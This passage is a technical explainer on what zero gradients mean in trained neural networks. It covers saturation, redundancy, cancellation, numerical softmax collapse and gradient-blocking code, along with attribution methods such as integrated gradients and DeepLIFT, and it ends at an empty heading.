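# What a zero gradient means in a trained neural network

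## What a gradient measures and five ways it can be zero

A gradient is the list of rates at which one number changes as each of several others changes very slightly. Researchers use gradients to train neural networks, and afterwards to find out which parts of a network matter for its behaviour. Many of the rates they find are zero or nearly zero. A zero sometimes means that the part does nothing, but a part that contributes a lot to the network's behaviour can also have a zero gradient, for at least four different reasons.

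A neural network is a function made up of many small functions called units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice for the fixed function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Boston University's *Neural Networks I* writes a whole network as a chain of such steps, h₁ = f(β₀ + Ω₀x), h₂ = f(β₁ + Ω₁h₁), and so on, where x is the input, each Ω is a table of weights, each β is a list of biases, and f is the fixed function. The last step omits f and gives the output.

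A language model outputs logits, which are raw scores, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and sum to one. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

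Someone who studies a trained network will meet gradients of three kinds:

- The gradient of an output with respect to the input, for instance of one logit with respect to the pixels of an image.
- The gradient of an output with respect to an internal activation, such as that of one unit halfway through the network.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. This is the one that training uses, and as 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* sets it out, it has one entry for every weight and every bias in the network.

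Input and activation gradients are computed for one input at a time, and they are gradients of a metric, a single number that the researcher chooses to read from the output, typically the difference between two logits. The loss gradient is an average over the training data, and training aims to bring it close to zero. A tiny loss gradient is therefore roughly what a successful run should produce, while a zero input gradient has no such ready explanation. Averaging can also make the loss gradient zero. If half the examples would increase a weight and the other half would decrease it by the same amount, the average is zero even though no single example's gradient is zero.

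The gradient gives the best linear approximation of a function at a point: f(y + εv) = f(y) + ε∇f(y)·v + o(ε), where v is a direction, ε is a small distance and o(ε) is a remainder that shrinks faster than ε. From this definition, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* that if an entry of the gradient is close to zero, one can be reasonably confident that small changes to that coordinate have little influence on f. This conclusion does not extend to large changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature can change a prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero, because the function is flat around the point of measurement.

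### Products along a path, sums over paths

To see where a zero comes from, it helps to know how the number arises. The chain rule has two parts. Follow one route through the network from the quantity of interest to the output, and multiply the local derivatives of all the steps along it. Then do the same for every other route, and add up the products. In the notation of Du and colleagues, with v_i the quantity and v_N the output:

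dv_N/dv_i = Σ (over paths from i to N) Π (over steps j→k on the path) dv_k/dv_j

Summing over paths is necessary because most quantities in a network feed into several others, and the University of Edinburgh's *Backpropagation of Derivatives* explains that the effects through each use are added. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, reuses intermediate results to compute the same total in time proportional to the number of connections, but it doesn't give the contributions of individual paths.

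A gradient can therefore be zero either because every path contains a factor of zero or because some paths have non-zero products that cancel. Zero factors are common in networks with ReLUs. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the ReLU's derivative as 1 when the unit's summed input is positive, 0 when it is negative, and undefined at exactly zero, where software often uses 0. A ReLU with a negative summed input makes the product zero along every path that runs through it.

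Cancellation is just as easy to produce. Du and colleagues illustrate their rule with the function f(x, y) = eˣ + (x − y)y. The variable y affects the output through two paths, once as the multiplier and once, with a minus sign, inside the bracket. The first path contributes x − y to the derivative with respect to y, and the second contributes −y. At x = 2 and y = 1 these contributions are +1 and −1, so the derivative is zero.

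However, whether a path has a factor of zero depends on how the function is computed. With x fixed at 2, the part of this function that depends on y is (2 − y)y, which equals 1 − (y − 1)². The second form has only one path, if squaring counts as a single step, and that path has a factor of zero at y = 1 because the derivative of the square is 2(y − 1). The function and its gradient are the same in both forms. Gradients do not depend on how a network computes its function, a property that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call implementation invariance in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Finding which factor was zero therefore explains the arithmetic, but not what the zero means for the network's behaviour. Settling that requires looking further from the point or intervening.

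### Slope, curvature and interventions

The slope of the metric along one coordinate is that coordinate's entry in the gradient. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes from point to point. With many coordinates, these second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, whose mixed entries measure how moving one coordinate changes the slope along another.

A point with zero slope in every direction is a critical point. Every local maximum of a smooth function is a critical point, because no direction leads uphill from a peak. But a critical point need not be a maximum or a minimum, as the University of Sydney's notes on functions of several variables stress. In one variable, a point with zero slope and a negative second derivative must be a local maximum. On a plateau, the function is constant or nearly constant, and its slope and curvature are both close to zero.

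Slope and curvature describe how a function behaves near a point, while an intervention shows the effect of a finite change. The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero, its average or another fixed value to see how the output changes. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) ablated filters (groups of units that share weights) in an image classifier that had 5,484 of them, switching a filter off by setting its bias to minus infinity. They ranked the filters with a gradient-based score and removed the top ones. On 100 test images, removing an average of 3.7 filters was enough to change the prediction.

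Activation patching uses a more natural replacement value. The researcher takes two inputs, say a question and a variant of it with a different answer, and records the component's activation on the variant. Then the model runs on the original question with that one activation overwritten. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component n as

I(n) = L(M(x_clean | do(n ← n(x_noise)))) − L(M(x_clean))

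where M is the model, L the metric, x_clean the original input, x_noise the variant, and "do" stands for the overwriting. Everything downstream of n recomputes in response.

Interventions are much more direct than gradients, but researchers still use gradients, mostly because they take less computation. Each intervention needs its own run of the model. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, and patching them one by one would take about as many runs. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch from two forward runs and one backward run, by multiplying the difference between the original and replacement activations by the gradient. Researchers therefore tend to start with gradients, and then have many zeros to interpret.

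### A function with six zero derivatives

All five kinds of zero fit into one small function. It has six inputs, and its output is the sum of five parts:

- A = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), at a = 2
- B = 1 − (b − 1)², at b = 1
- C = 1 − ReLU(1 − c₁ − c₂), at c₁ = c₂ = 1
- D = ReLU(d − 5), where the data keep d between 0 and 1
- E = e − e, at e = 1, where e reaches the output directly as +e and through a second unit as −e

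At this point A, B and C are each 1 while D and E are 0, so the output is 3. All six partial derivatives are zero, so the gradient alone gives no reason to treat any input differently from the others.

Part A is the standard example from Sundararajan and colleagues. At a = 2 the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so A is 1. As a falls, A stays at 1 until a drops below 1, then falls by the same amount as a and reaches 0 at a = 0. The unit is saturated at a = 2, meaning that its output has levelled off. Setting a to 0 lowers A from 1 to 0, but replacing it with 1.5 leaves A at 1, so patching from an input on which a was 1.5 would also have shown no effect. To deal with saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along the path from a reference value to the actual one.

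The same thing happens inside a network. Dhamdhere and colleagues take an input x = 1, double it to y = 2, and cap the result at 1. (They print the cap as a maximum, but the example only works with min(y, 1).) The gradient of the output with respect to the hidden unit y is zero, even though the output would be 0 if y were 0.

B also falls by 1 when its input goes to 0, so ablation alone can't distinguish it from A. But they respond differently to small changes in input. The second derivative of B is −2, and any move away from b = 1, up or down, lowers it. A step of 1 lowers B by 1, and a step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.01, whereas a step of 0.1 doesn't change A at all.

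C comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to show that gradients and one-at-a-time interventions can both fail. When c₁ = c₂ = 1, the ReLU again receives −1. If either input is removed, the ReLU receives 0 and still outputs 0, so C does not change. C drops to 0 only when both are removed. The paper classifies this as saturation, with good reason, since C is A with its input of 2 split equally between c₁ and c₂. It still deserves its own name because removing a single input reveals the dependence in A but not in C.

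D never changes, because its ReLU switches on only when d is above 5, and d never exceeds 1 in the data. D is the only one of the five parts that the network simply doesn't use, and even that is true only for this data. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* uses a similar switched-off ReLU to argue the opposite, that a zero gradient does not make a feature globally unimportant, since moving the input across the threshold would activate it. Which reading is better depends on how far the threshold is from any input the network will receive, and for D that distance is large.

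In E, the direct path has a derivative of +1 and the path through the second unit has a derivative of −1. Setting e to 0 removes both contributions, so E stays at 0. If the second unit is instead held at its old value of −1 while e goes to 0, E falls to −1. Kramár and colleagues do the equivalent in language models by zeroing the gradient that flows back through one layer, which amounts to holding that layer's output fixed. Dropping the second path in E this way leaves a gradient of +1. Whether e matters depends on whether the question is about the total or the separate paths. The total, e − e, is zero whatever e is, but each path still depends on e, so damaging either one would change E.

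| Part | Slope | Curvature | Effect of setting the input to 0 | Name of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | falls by 1 | saturation |
| B | 0 | −2 | falls by 1 | maximum |
| C | 0 for both inputs | 0 | none for one input alone; falls by 1 if both go | redundancy |
| D | 0 | 0 | none | disuse |
| E | 0 (+1 and −1) | 0 | none; falls by 1 if the second path keeps its old value | cancellation |

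Curvature identifies only B. The mixed second derivative of c₁ and c₂ doesn't reveal the redundancy in C, because C is flat in every direction for some distance around this point and the derivative is therefore zero. Ablating the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 1 for A and 1 for B, a total of 2, but setting all six inputs to 0 at once lowers it from 3 to 0. The remaining 1 comes from C. A gap like this is a useful warning in real models, although their parts interact and the sums are seldom so clean. D and E give the same result in every test except the one that separates E's paths.

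This suggests an order for the checks. The first is whether the choice of metric or the computer's arithmetic produced the zero, since that would make the other checks pointless. The next is to make a large change to the input or activation, which can reveal saturation; the softmax in a language model's attention layers needs its own version of this test. If the change has no effect, removing components together can reveal redundancy, and holding paths fixed can reveal cancellation. If it does have an effect, curvature helps to tell a maximum from a plateau. Disuse should be considered only after these tests have found nothing, because no single test can establish it. Loss gradients with respect to the weights are best left until last. Training is designed to push them towards zero, so the questions are whether it has reached a minimum or stalled, and how many flat directions (changes to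 the weights that leave the loss unchanged) there are at the point where it stopped.

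## Checking that the zero is not produced by the metric or the arithmetic

A gradient can be zero because of the metric, the limited precision of the computer's numbers, or a line of code that blocks the gradient, regardless of what the network has learned. All three causes are fairly easy to rule out, and any one of them can make every gradient in a model zero.

### Divergences from the model's own output

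To study an intervention's effect on the whole output rather than on one pair of answers, a researcher may measure how far it moves the model's probabilities from their original values. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k), where p is the original distribution over tokens and q is the new one. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

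Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that attribution patching cannot work when the metric is the KL divergence between the model's original output distribution, p, and its output distribution after an intervention, q. Before any intervention q equals p, so the divergence is at its minimum of 0 and every gradient is zero. The chain rule gives the same result. The derivative of the divergence with respect to logit k is q_k − p_k, which is 0 for every k when q equals p, and every path from a component to the metric runs through one of these derivatives. Any other smooth measure of distance from the model's own output has the same defect. Syed and colleagues instead use task-specific metrics, such as the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.

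KL divergence works for measuring the effect of actual interventions. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, raising one logit by 1 produces a divergence of 0.12, even though the slope at the start is zero. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call it a reasonable metric for finding circuits by patching. A researcher can also use KL with gradients by computing p on the original prompt and taking the gradient on a run of the variant prompt, where q differs from p and the gradient is generally not zero.

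A gradient that is truly zero may be computed as a small nonzero number. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) describes training a network to match the outputs of another network with identical weights, so the true gradient at the start was zero. Standard code computes p and q through slightly different operations, and subtracting them left a residue of about 10⁻³ in bf16 (a 16-bit format), 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit numbers and 10⁻¹⁷ in 64-bit numbers. Ranking components by gradients like these would order them by rounding error.

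### Probabilities and logits

With two possible answers, the probability of the first depends only on the gap z between its logit and the other one: p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its slope is

dp/dz = e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)² = p(1 − p)

because e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is 1 − p. For the logarithm of the probability, dividing by p leaves a slope of 1 − p.

| Probability p | Logit gap z | Slope of p | Slope of ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
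| 0.0005 | −7.6 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The chain rule multiplies every gradient further back by this slope. A component with the same effect on the logit gap in two prompts will therefore have a gradient 2,500 times smaller where p is 0.9999 than where p is 0.5. Large changes in the gap also move p less when p is already near 1. Adding 2 to the gap takes p from 0.5 to 0.88, but from 0.99 only to 0.9986. Using the log-probability avoids the problem when p is low, but not when p is close to 1.

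Even interventions can miss components when the probability is in the flat stretch near p = 0. Zhang and Nanda patched attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier work had found two heads that make the right answer less likely. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Patching one of these heads back in could hardly lower it further, so the probability metric detected neither head, though the logit difference could still show them.

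Logits also have drawbacks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can raise the logit difference, because it takes probability away from the wrong answer the model had favoured. A single logit has an arbitrary baseline, since adding 1 to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that probabilities, unlike raw logits, show how a token ranks against the rest of the vocabulary, how models with different logit scales compare, and whether a change is specific to the tokens of interest.

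The logit difference also creates zeros. A head that raises the logits of all names equally has no effect on the difference between Mary and John, although it may be the reason the model outputs a name at all. Researchers often want to exclude such effects, but the zero then means only that the head doesn't affect the difference between the two names. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics and also looking at the individual logits. For gradients, each additional metric takes one more backward pass.

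### Small terms lost in rounding

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Just above 1, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and addition rounds to the nearest one, so adding less than half that spacing to 1 gives exactly 1. The spacing is much finer near zero, so 4 × 10⁻⁸ can be stored accurately by itself but is lost when added to 1.

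Softmax often adds very small numbers to larger ones, and rounding can erase the small ones. Standard code subtracts the largest logit from every logit to keep the exponentials from overflowing, so the largest term in the sum is e⁰ = 1. Take two classes with logits 17 and 0, where the first is correct. The sum should be 1 + e⁻¹⁷, or 1.000000041, but 32-bit arithmetic returns 1. The correct class then has a probability of exactly 1, the loss is −ln 1 = 0, and the gradient for the correct logit, p − 1, is 0 instead of −4.1 × 10⁻⁸. The gradient for the wrong logit is e⁻¹⁷ divided by the sum, which still comes out as 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ because e⁻¹⁷ in the numerator is not added to a larger number.

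Barron and colleagues put the logit gap at which the correct class's gradient disappears at about 5.5 in bf16, 16.6 in 32-bit numbers and 36.7 in 64-bit numbers. (Some papers give 16 for 32-bit numbers because they count the full spacing rather than half of it.) The gap must be wider when there are more classes, because the sum of all the other exponentials has to be small enough. With 50,000 other tokens at equal logits, the gap would have to grow by ln 50,000, or 10.8. Barron and colleagues consider such extreme gaps uncommon in ordinary large-scale training. In bf16, however, the gradient disappears at a probability of only 99.6%.

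One easy test is to add up the computed gradients of this loss with respect to the logits. The true gradients always sum to zero, so a sum about as large in magnitude as the remaining nonzero gradients suggests that one was wrongly computed as zero. Another easy test is to convert the logits to 64-bit numbers before the softmax and recompute the gradients. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that this change alone, with the weights still in 32 bits, removed recurring spikes in the training loss. The spikes had occurred because the wrong classes' gradients kept moving the weights while the correct class's gradient was zero.

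### What softmax collapse does to learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named this rounding error softmax collapse. They were studying grokking, where a network fits its training data perfectly but starts to do well on new examples only much later. In their main task, addition modulo 113, the network sees two numbers below 113 and must give the remainder of their sum after division by 113. They also used sparse parity (whether a few chosen bits of a long binary string contain an odd number of ones) and 200 handwritten digits. The networks were small, with either two hidden layers of 200 units or a one-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models.

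After every pass through the data, they checked for collapse by counting the examples whose computed sum of exponentials exactly equalled the correct class's exponential. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in. Collapse happened earlier with a 16-bit softmax or less training data, and later with a 64-bit softmax, which left more time to generalise. With 40% of the possible pairs as training data, test accuracy never changed, even with 64-bit numbers.

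Prieto and colleagues tested whether the missing gradients caused learning to stop or only coincided with it. They took a network that was generalising and removed the correct class's gradient from pass 6,000 onwards. Learning stopped in much the same way.

They also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly: x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. Without weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, the networks had not generalised with softmax, but they did with this "StableMax". This is weaker evidence about rounding than the comparison of precisions, because StableMax also changes the true gradients. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, from 69.3% to 65.9%.

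Barron and colleagues make a cleaner comparison because they keep the softmax and change only the arithmetic. Their code sums the smaller exponentials separately and passes the total s to a routine that computes ln(1 + s) accurately for tiny s. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, networks trained with the standard and corrected losses improved together until they reached 61% test accuracy, when the gap reached the 32-bit limit. Accuracy then fell to 23% with the standard loss and rose to 85% with the corrected one.

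The logits grow so large because, once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a constant above 1 lowers the loss without changing any prediction. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the logits by cᴸ, so the weights can lower the loss by growing without changing direction. Prieto and colleagues found that, after networks had fitted the training data, the updates pointed largely in the direction of the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would be the same direction). When they removed the part of the gradient that points along the weights, the networks generalised without the long delay.

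However, large logits can slow learning before anything is rounded to zero. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) held the weight norm fixed at a raised level and divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Returning the logits to their normal scale removed 83% of the extra delay in learning in one setting and 89% in another. Truong describes this range of weight norms as free of softmax collapse. The 64-bit test distinguishes this kind of slowdown from rounding to zero. If the gradient is small but non-zero in 32 bits and nearly the same in 64 bits, the function really is that flat.

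A weight can stop moving even when its gradient is not zero, because subtracting a tiny update from a much larger weight can round back to the same weight. In one run with plain gradient descent, Prieto and colleagues saw the share of updates lost this way rise substantially while the number of gradients that were exactly zero stayed stable.

### Code that blocks the gradient

Automatic differentiation, the software that carries out backpropagation, differentiates the operations in the code, and some operations have no useful derivative:

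- Rounding and hard thresholds produce staircases. Their derivative is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps. Accuracy is a metric of this kind, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists.
- Top-k selection keeps the k largest values and drops the rest. The kept values pass gradients back, but a dropped value gets exactly zero, even if a slight increase would have put it among the k.
- A detached tensor is an array of numbers that the programmer has told the software to treat as a constant. The output still depends on it, but no gradient flows back through it.

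Detaching is often deliberate. Barron and colleagues use it in their code to return the ordinary loss while substituting a more accurate gradient. Because the gradient can be changed without changing the output, checking that the output is correct doesn't verify the gradient.

Missing values can also turn into zeros. The PyTorch library can return "None" as the gradient for an array with no recorded path to the output, and analysis code sometimes fills such gaps with zeros. Code can also replace NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined operation, with 0, which makes the error indistinguishable from the zero gradient of a flat function. An earlier version of Barron and colleagues' published code gave NaN gradients when all logits but one were effectively minus infinity, as happens when a language model masks out later tokens.

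### Finite differences at several step sizes

All of these cases call for a test that does not use backpropagation. Move the quantity x up and down by a step h, run the model both times, and compute

D(h) = [f(x + h) − f(x − h)]/(2h)

As h shrinks, D(h) should approach the gradient. The table shows this check for four cases where backpropagation returns 0. The first is part A of the six-input function above, 1 − ReLU(1 − a), at a = 2. In the fourth case, x is the correct logit in the example with a gap of 17, and the differences use 64-bit numbers.

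| Case | Backpropagation | D(2) | D(0.1) | D(0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated ReLU (part A) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| x rounded to the nearest 0.1, at x = 0.52 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x, with x detached | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Loss at a logit gap of 17, gradient in 32 bits | 0 | −7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | −4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | −4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The differences settle at 0 for the saturated ReLU and the rounded number, so backpropagation computed those gradients correctly. For the detached tensor and the collapsed softmax, they settle at a nonzero value, which means those zeros are errors in the computation. The rounded number's zero is correct but of little use, because the output follows x with a slope of 1 over any distance much larger than 0.1.

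Using only one small step would be a mistake, because rounding can also hide the change that a small step makes. Near 10, 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart. If a logit near 10 has a slope of 0.001, a step of 0.0001 in each direction changes it by only 2 × 10⁻⁷ in total, so the computed difference will usually be 0. A step of 0.1 changes it by 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is easy to detect. For the same reason, the differences in the last row would be 0 at the two smaller steps in 32-bit arithmetic, and the test would appear to confirm the error.

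The researcher can test thousands of zeros together by moving all the coordinates with a reported zero at once, each by a random amount proportional to h. If D(h) settles at a nonzero value, at least one of the zeros is wrong, and repeatedly halving the group and retesting will locate it. A few random directions are better than one because errors can cancel in a single direction. Any randomness in the model, such as dropout (switching off random units during training), has to be off or identical in both runs.

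It helps to compare f(x + h) and f(x − h) separately with f(x), as well as computing the central difference D(h) = (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / (2h). At a symmetric peak, both values fall by the same amount, so D(h) is 0 at every step size even though the output changes. At a ReLU whose input is exactly zero, D(h) is half the slope on the active side at every step size, while software usually reports a gradient of 0. The separate values show that this mismatch comes from a corner, flat on one side and sloping on the other, rather than from a broken computation.

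## Saturated units: measuring the effect of a large change

If the metric and the arithmetic are sound, a zero gradient means that the output is flat around the current value, but it doesn't show how far the flat stretch extends. On a straight line, slope times distance gives the effect of any change. Once a function has levelled off, the same multiplication applies the zero slope of the flat part to the whole distance. That is why it gave zero for part A of the six-input function, 1 − ReLU(1 − a), when a went from 2 to 0, although the output of that part fell.

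A function can also flatten gradually. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, whose slope at x = 1 is 5e⁻⁵, or about 0.034. Extrapolating from that slope gives a fall of 0.034 when x goes from 1 to 0, but the true fall is 0.993, about 29 times as much. Including the curvature at x = 1 raises the estimate only to 0.12.

If a single unit may be saturated, we can measure its effect by setting it to a value beyond the flat stretch and seeing how the output changes. But an image has thousands of pixels, and many of them may have tiny gradients. Changing them one at a time takes thousands of runs, while changing them all at once gives only their total effect. Path methods divide that total among the inputs.

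### Images scaled from black to full brightness

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) showed how common saturation was in Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, yet most of the pixels with large gradients lay above the camera or to its left. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966, so the label did not depend on them.

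They then took 30 random ImageNet images and multiplied every pixel by a factor α, which ran from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). As α rose, the score of the top class leveled off for all 30 images. For most of them, it hardly changed after about α = 0.2.

The softmax alone doesn't explain this flattening, because the logits flattened too, and so did the curves for images whose final probability was well below 1. Activations in the hidden layers also leveled off. In the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance between the activations for the dimmed image and the original was below 0.01 once α passed 0.6.

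Two other networks also saturated, to different degrees. In a recurrent language model, Sundararajan and colleagues scaled the vectors for ten context words, and the probability of the next word went flat near full scale in 19 of 20 passages. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, the flat region was much smaller, roughly from α = 0.9 to 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well. They did not test this hypothesis by following a network through training. Some flatness in the output is also desirable, because the network should still recognize a camera when the photograph is dim.

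### Integrated gradients

Over a short enough step along the path from black to full brightness, the gradient accurately divides the change in the score among the pixels. Integrated gradients adds up these small divisions. For a metric F, an actual input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope along the straight line from x′ to x, so the score is this average times the change in the feature.

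To calculate part A's score by hand, we can divide the path from the baseline a = 0 to a = 2 into four equal steps. The slopes at their midpoints, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is exactly how much A changes between a = 0 and a = 2.

This agreement is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores of all the features sum to F(x) − F(x′). Let g(α) be the value of F at the point a fraction α of the way along the path. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the derivatives taken at that point. Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores, which therefore equals g(1) − g(0), or F(x) − F(x′).

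Completeness implies the weaker sensitivity axiom, which requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. The plain gradient violates this axiom in part A. Integrated gradients satisfies it because the one feature that differs receives the whole change in output. But when only one feature differs, the integral is unnecessary, since the difference between the model's outputs on the input and the baseline is the same number.

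Completeness can also be used to check the numerical approximation, because software estimates the integral from a finite number of samples. For 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ between 0 and 1, four samples taken at the ends of the steps give 0.50, four midpoints give 0.93, and 50 midpoints give the correct 0.993. Sarpong and Commey give 20 to 300 steps as the usual range. If the scores don't add up to the change in output, the path needs more steps. A correct total doesn't guarantee that each score is accurate, because errors in individual scores can cancel.

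Integrated gradients and plain gradients gave very different results for the recurrent language model on real text. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave the word "than" a probability of 0.5307. The plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009, which is tiny and has the wrong sign, while its integrated-gradients score was 0.6609, by far the largest of the four words. The four integrated-gradients scores summed to 0.5322. Sundararajan and colleagues also compared the methods on 100 photographs with human-drawn boxes around the object. For 82 of them, integrated gradients placed a larger share of the total score inside the box than plain gradients did. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that a network may also rely on the background.

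### DeepLIFT and conductance

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in the paper that part C comes from, needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on a reference input and the actual input, and records how much each unit's input and output differ between the two runs. For a ReLU, DeepLIFT's basic rule, Rescale, divides the difference in output by the difference in input. The backward pass then uses this ratio, called a multiplier, where backpropagation would use the local derivative.

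In part A, with a reference of a = 0, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5, although the derivative at the actual input is 0. The two minus signs in the formula for A cancel, so a's score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as with integrated gradients.

The two methods don't always agree, because ratios over finite distances don't obey the chain rule. Consider two networks:

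- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function, which is 1 at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and 0 at the reference (0, 0). DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only the function's gradients. Sarpong and Commey describe conditions under which the two methods converge for small changes, but those conditions exclude skip connections and attention layers, which modern language models have.

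To score hidden units instead of inputs, Dhamdhere and colleagues route integrated gradients through them, which gives a quantity they call conductance. For a hidden unit y it is

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Conductance multiplies the output's slope with respect to the unit by the rate at which the unit is changing, and adds up this product along the path. In the earlier example, where the network doubles x to get y and caps the result at 1, the output's slope with respect to y is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 afterwards. Since y changes at a rate of 2, its conductance is 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1. The conductances of a whole layer sum to the change in output if every route through the network passes through that layer. Researchers who look for circuits in language models use similar path averages.

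The experimental evidence for conductance is mixed. On 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the scores of top-ranked filters with the drop in the logit when they removed each filter. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for the much simpler product of gradient and activation. They argue that the comparison favours the simpler measure because removing one filter at a time closely resembles taking a gradient. They also appear to have tested each measure on its own ten highest-ranked filters, and a saturated filter with a gradient of zero would never be among the top ten for gradient times activation. The test therefore provides little evidence about the errors that conductance is meant to fix.

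In a second test, they trained small classifiers on the filters that each measure ranked highest for a class. With five filters, the average accuracy over four tasks was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the averages were 88% and 84%.

### The choice of baseline and path

A path score measures the change from a particular baseline. For part A, the score is 1 from a baseline of 0, 0.5 from a baseline of 0.5, and 0 from a baseline of 1.5. All three scores are correct because A changes by those amounts.

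With several inputs, the baseline and the path also affect how the total is divided among them. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the baseline's effect with the product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). The table adds two bent paths, which change one input at a time.

| Baseline | Path | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
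| (0, 0) | x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | straight line | 0 | 1 |

Each row sums to 1, so completeness can't decide between them. The usual argument for the straight line is symmetry. It gives two inputs equal scores if they play interchangeable roles and have equal values in both the baseline and the actual input. This is a convention, though it seems a reasonable one.

When the baseline is a black image, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel scores 0 even if the network recognises the object by its dark parts. A zero from integrated gradients can therefore be as misleading as a zero gradient. Common alternatives to the black baseline are blurred images, the average image and random training examples. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most features'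 scores.

A straight path from a black image passes through very dark images, and a path between two sentences passes through mixtures of word vectors that correspond to no text. Training may have done little to determine the network's behaviour at these intermediate points, but its gradients there still enter the scores.

The central claim of Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy is that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They think scores should depend on the baseline, and see a fault only when a researcher leaves the baseline unstated or presents the resulting scores as the only valid ones. By the same reasoning, a difference between two methods' results is evidence about the model only if the methods share a baseline, a path and a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent. Someone investigating a zero therefore needs a baseline that fits the question. If the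 question is why the model answered Mary and not John, a prompt whose answer is John is a better baseline than a row of zeros.

### Noise from the flat stretches

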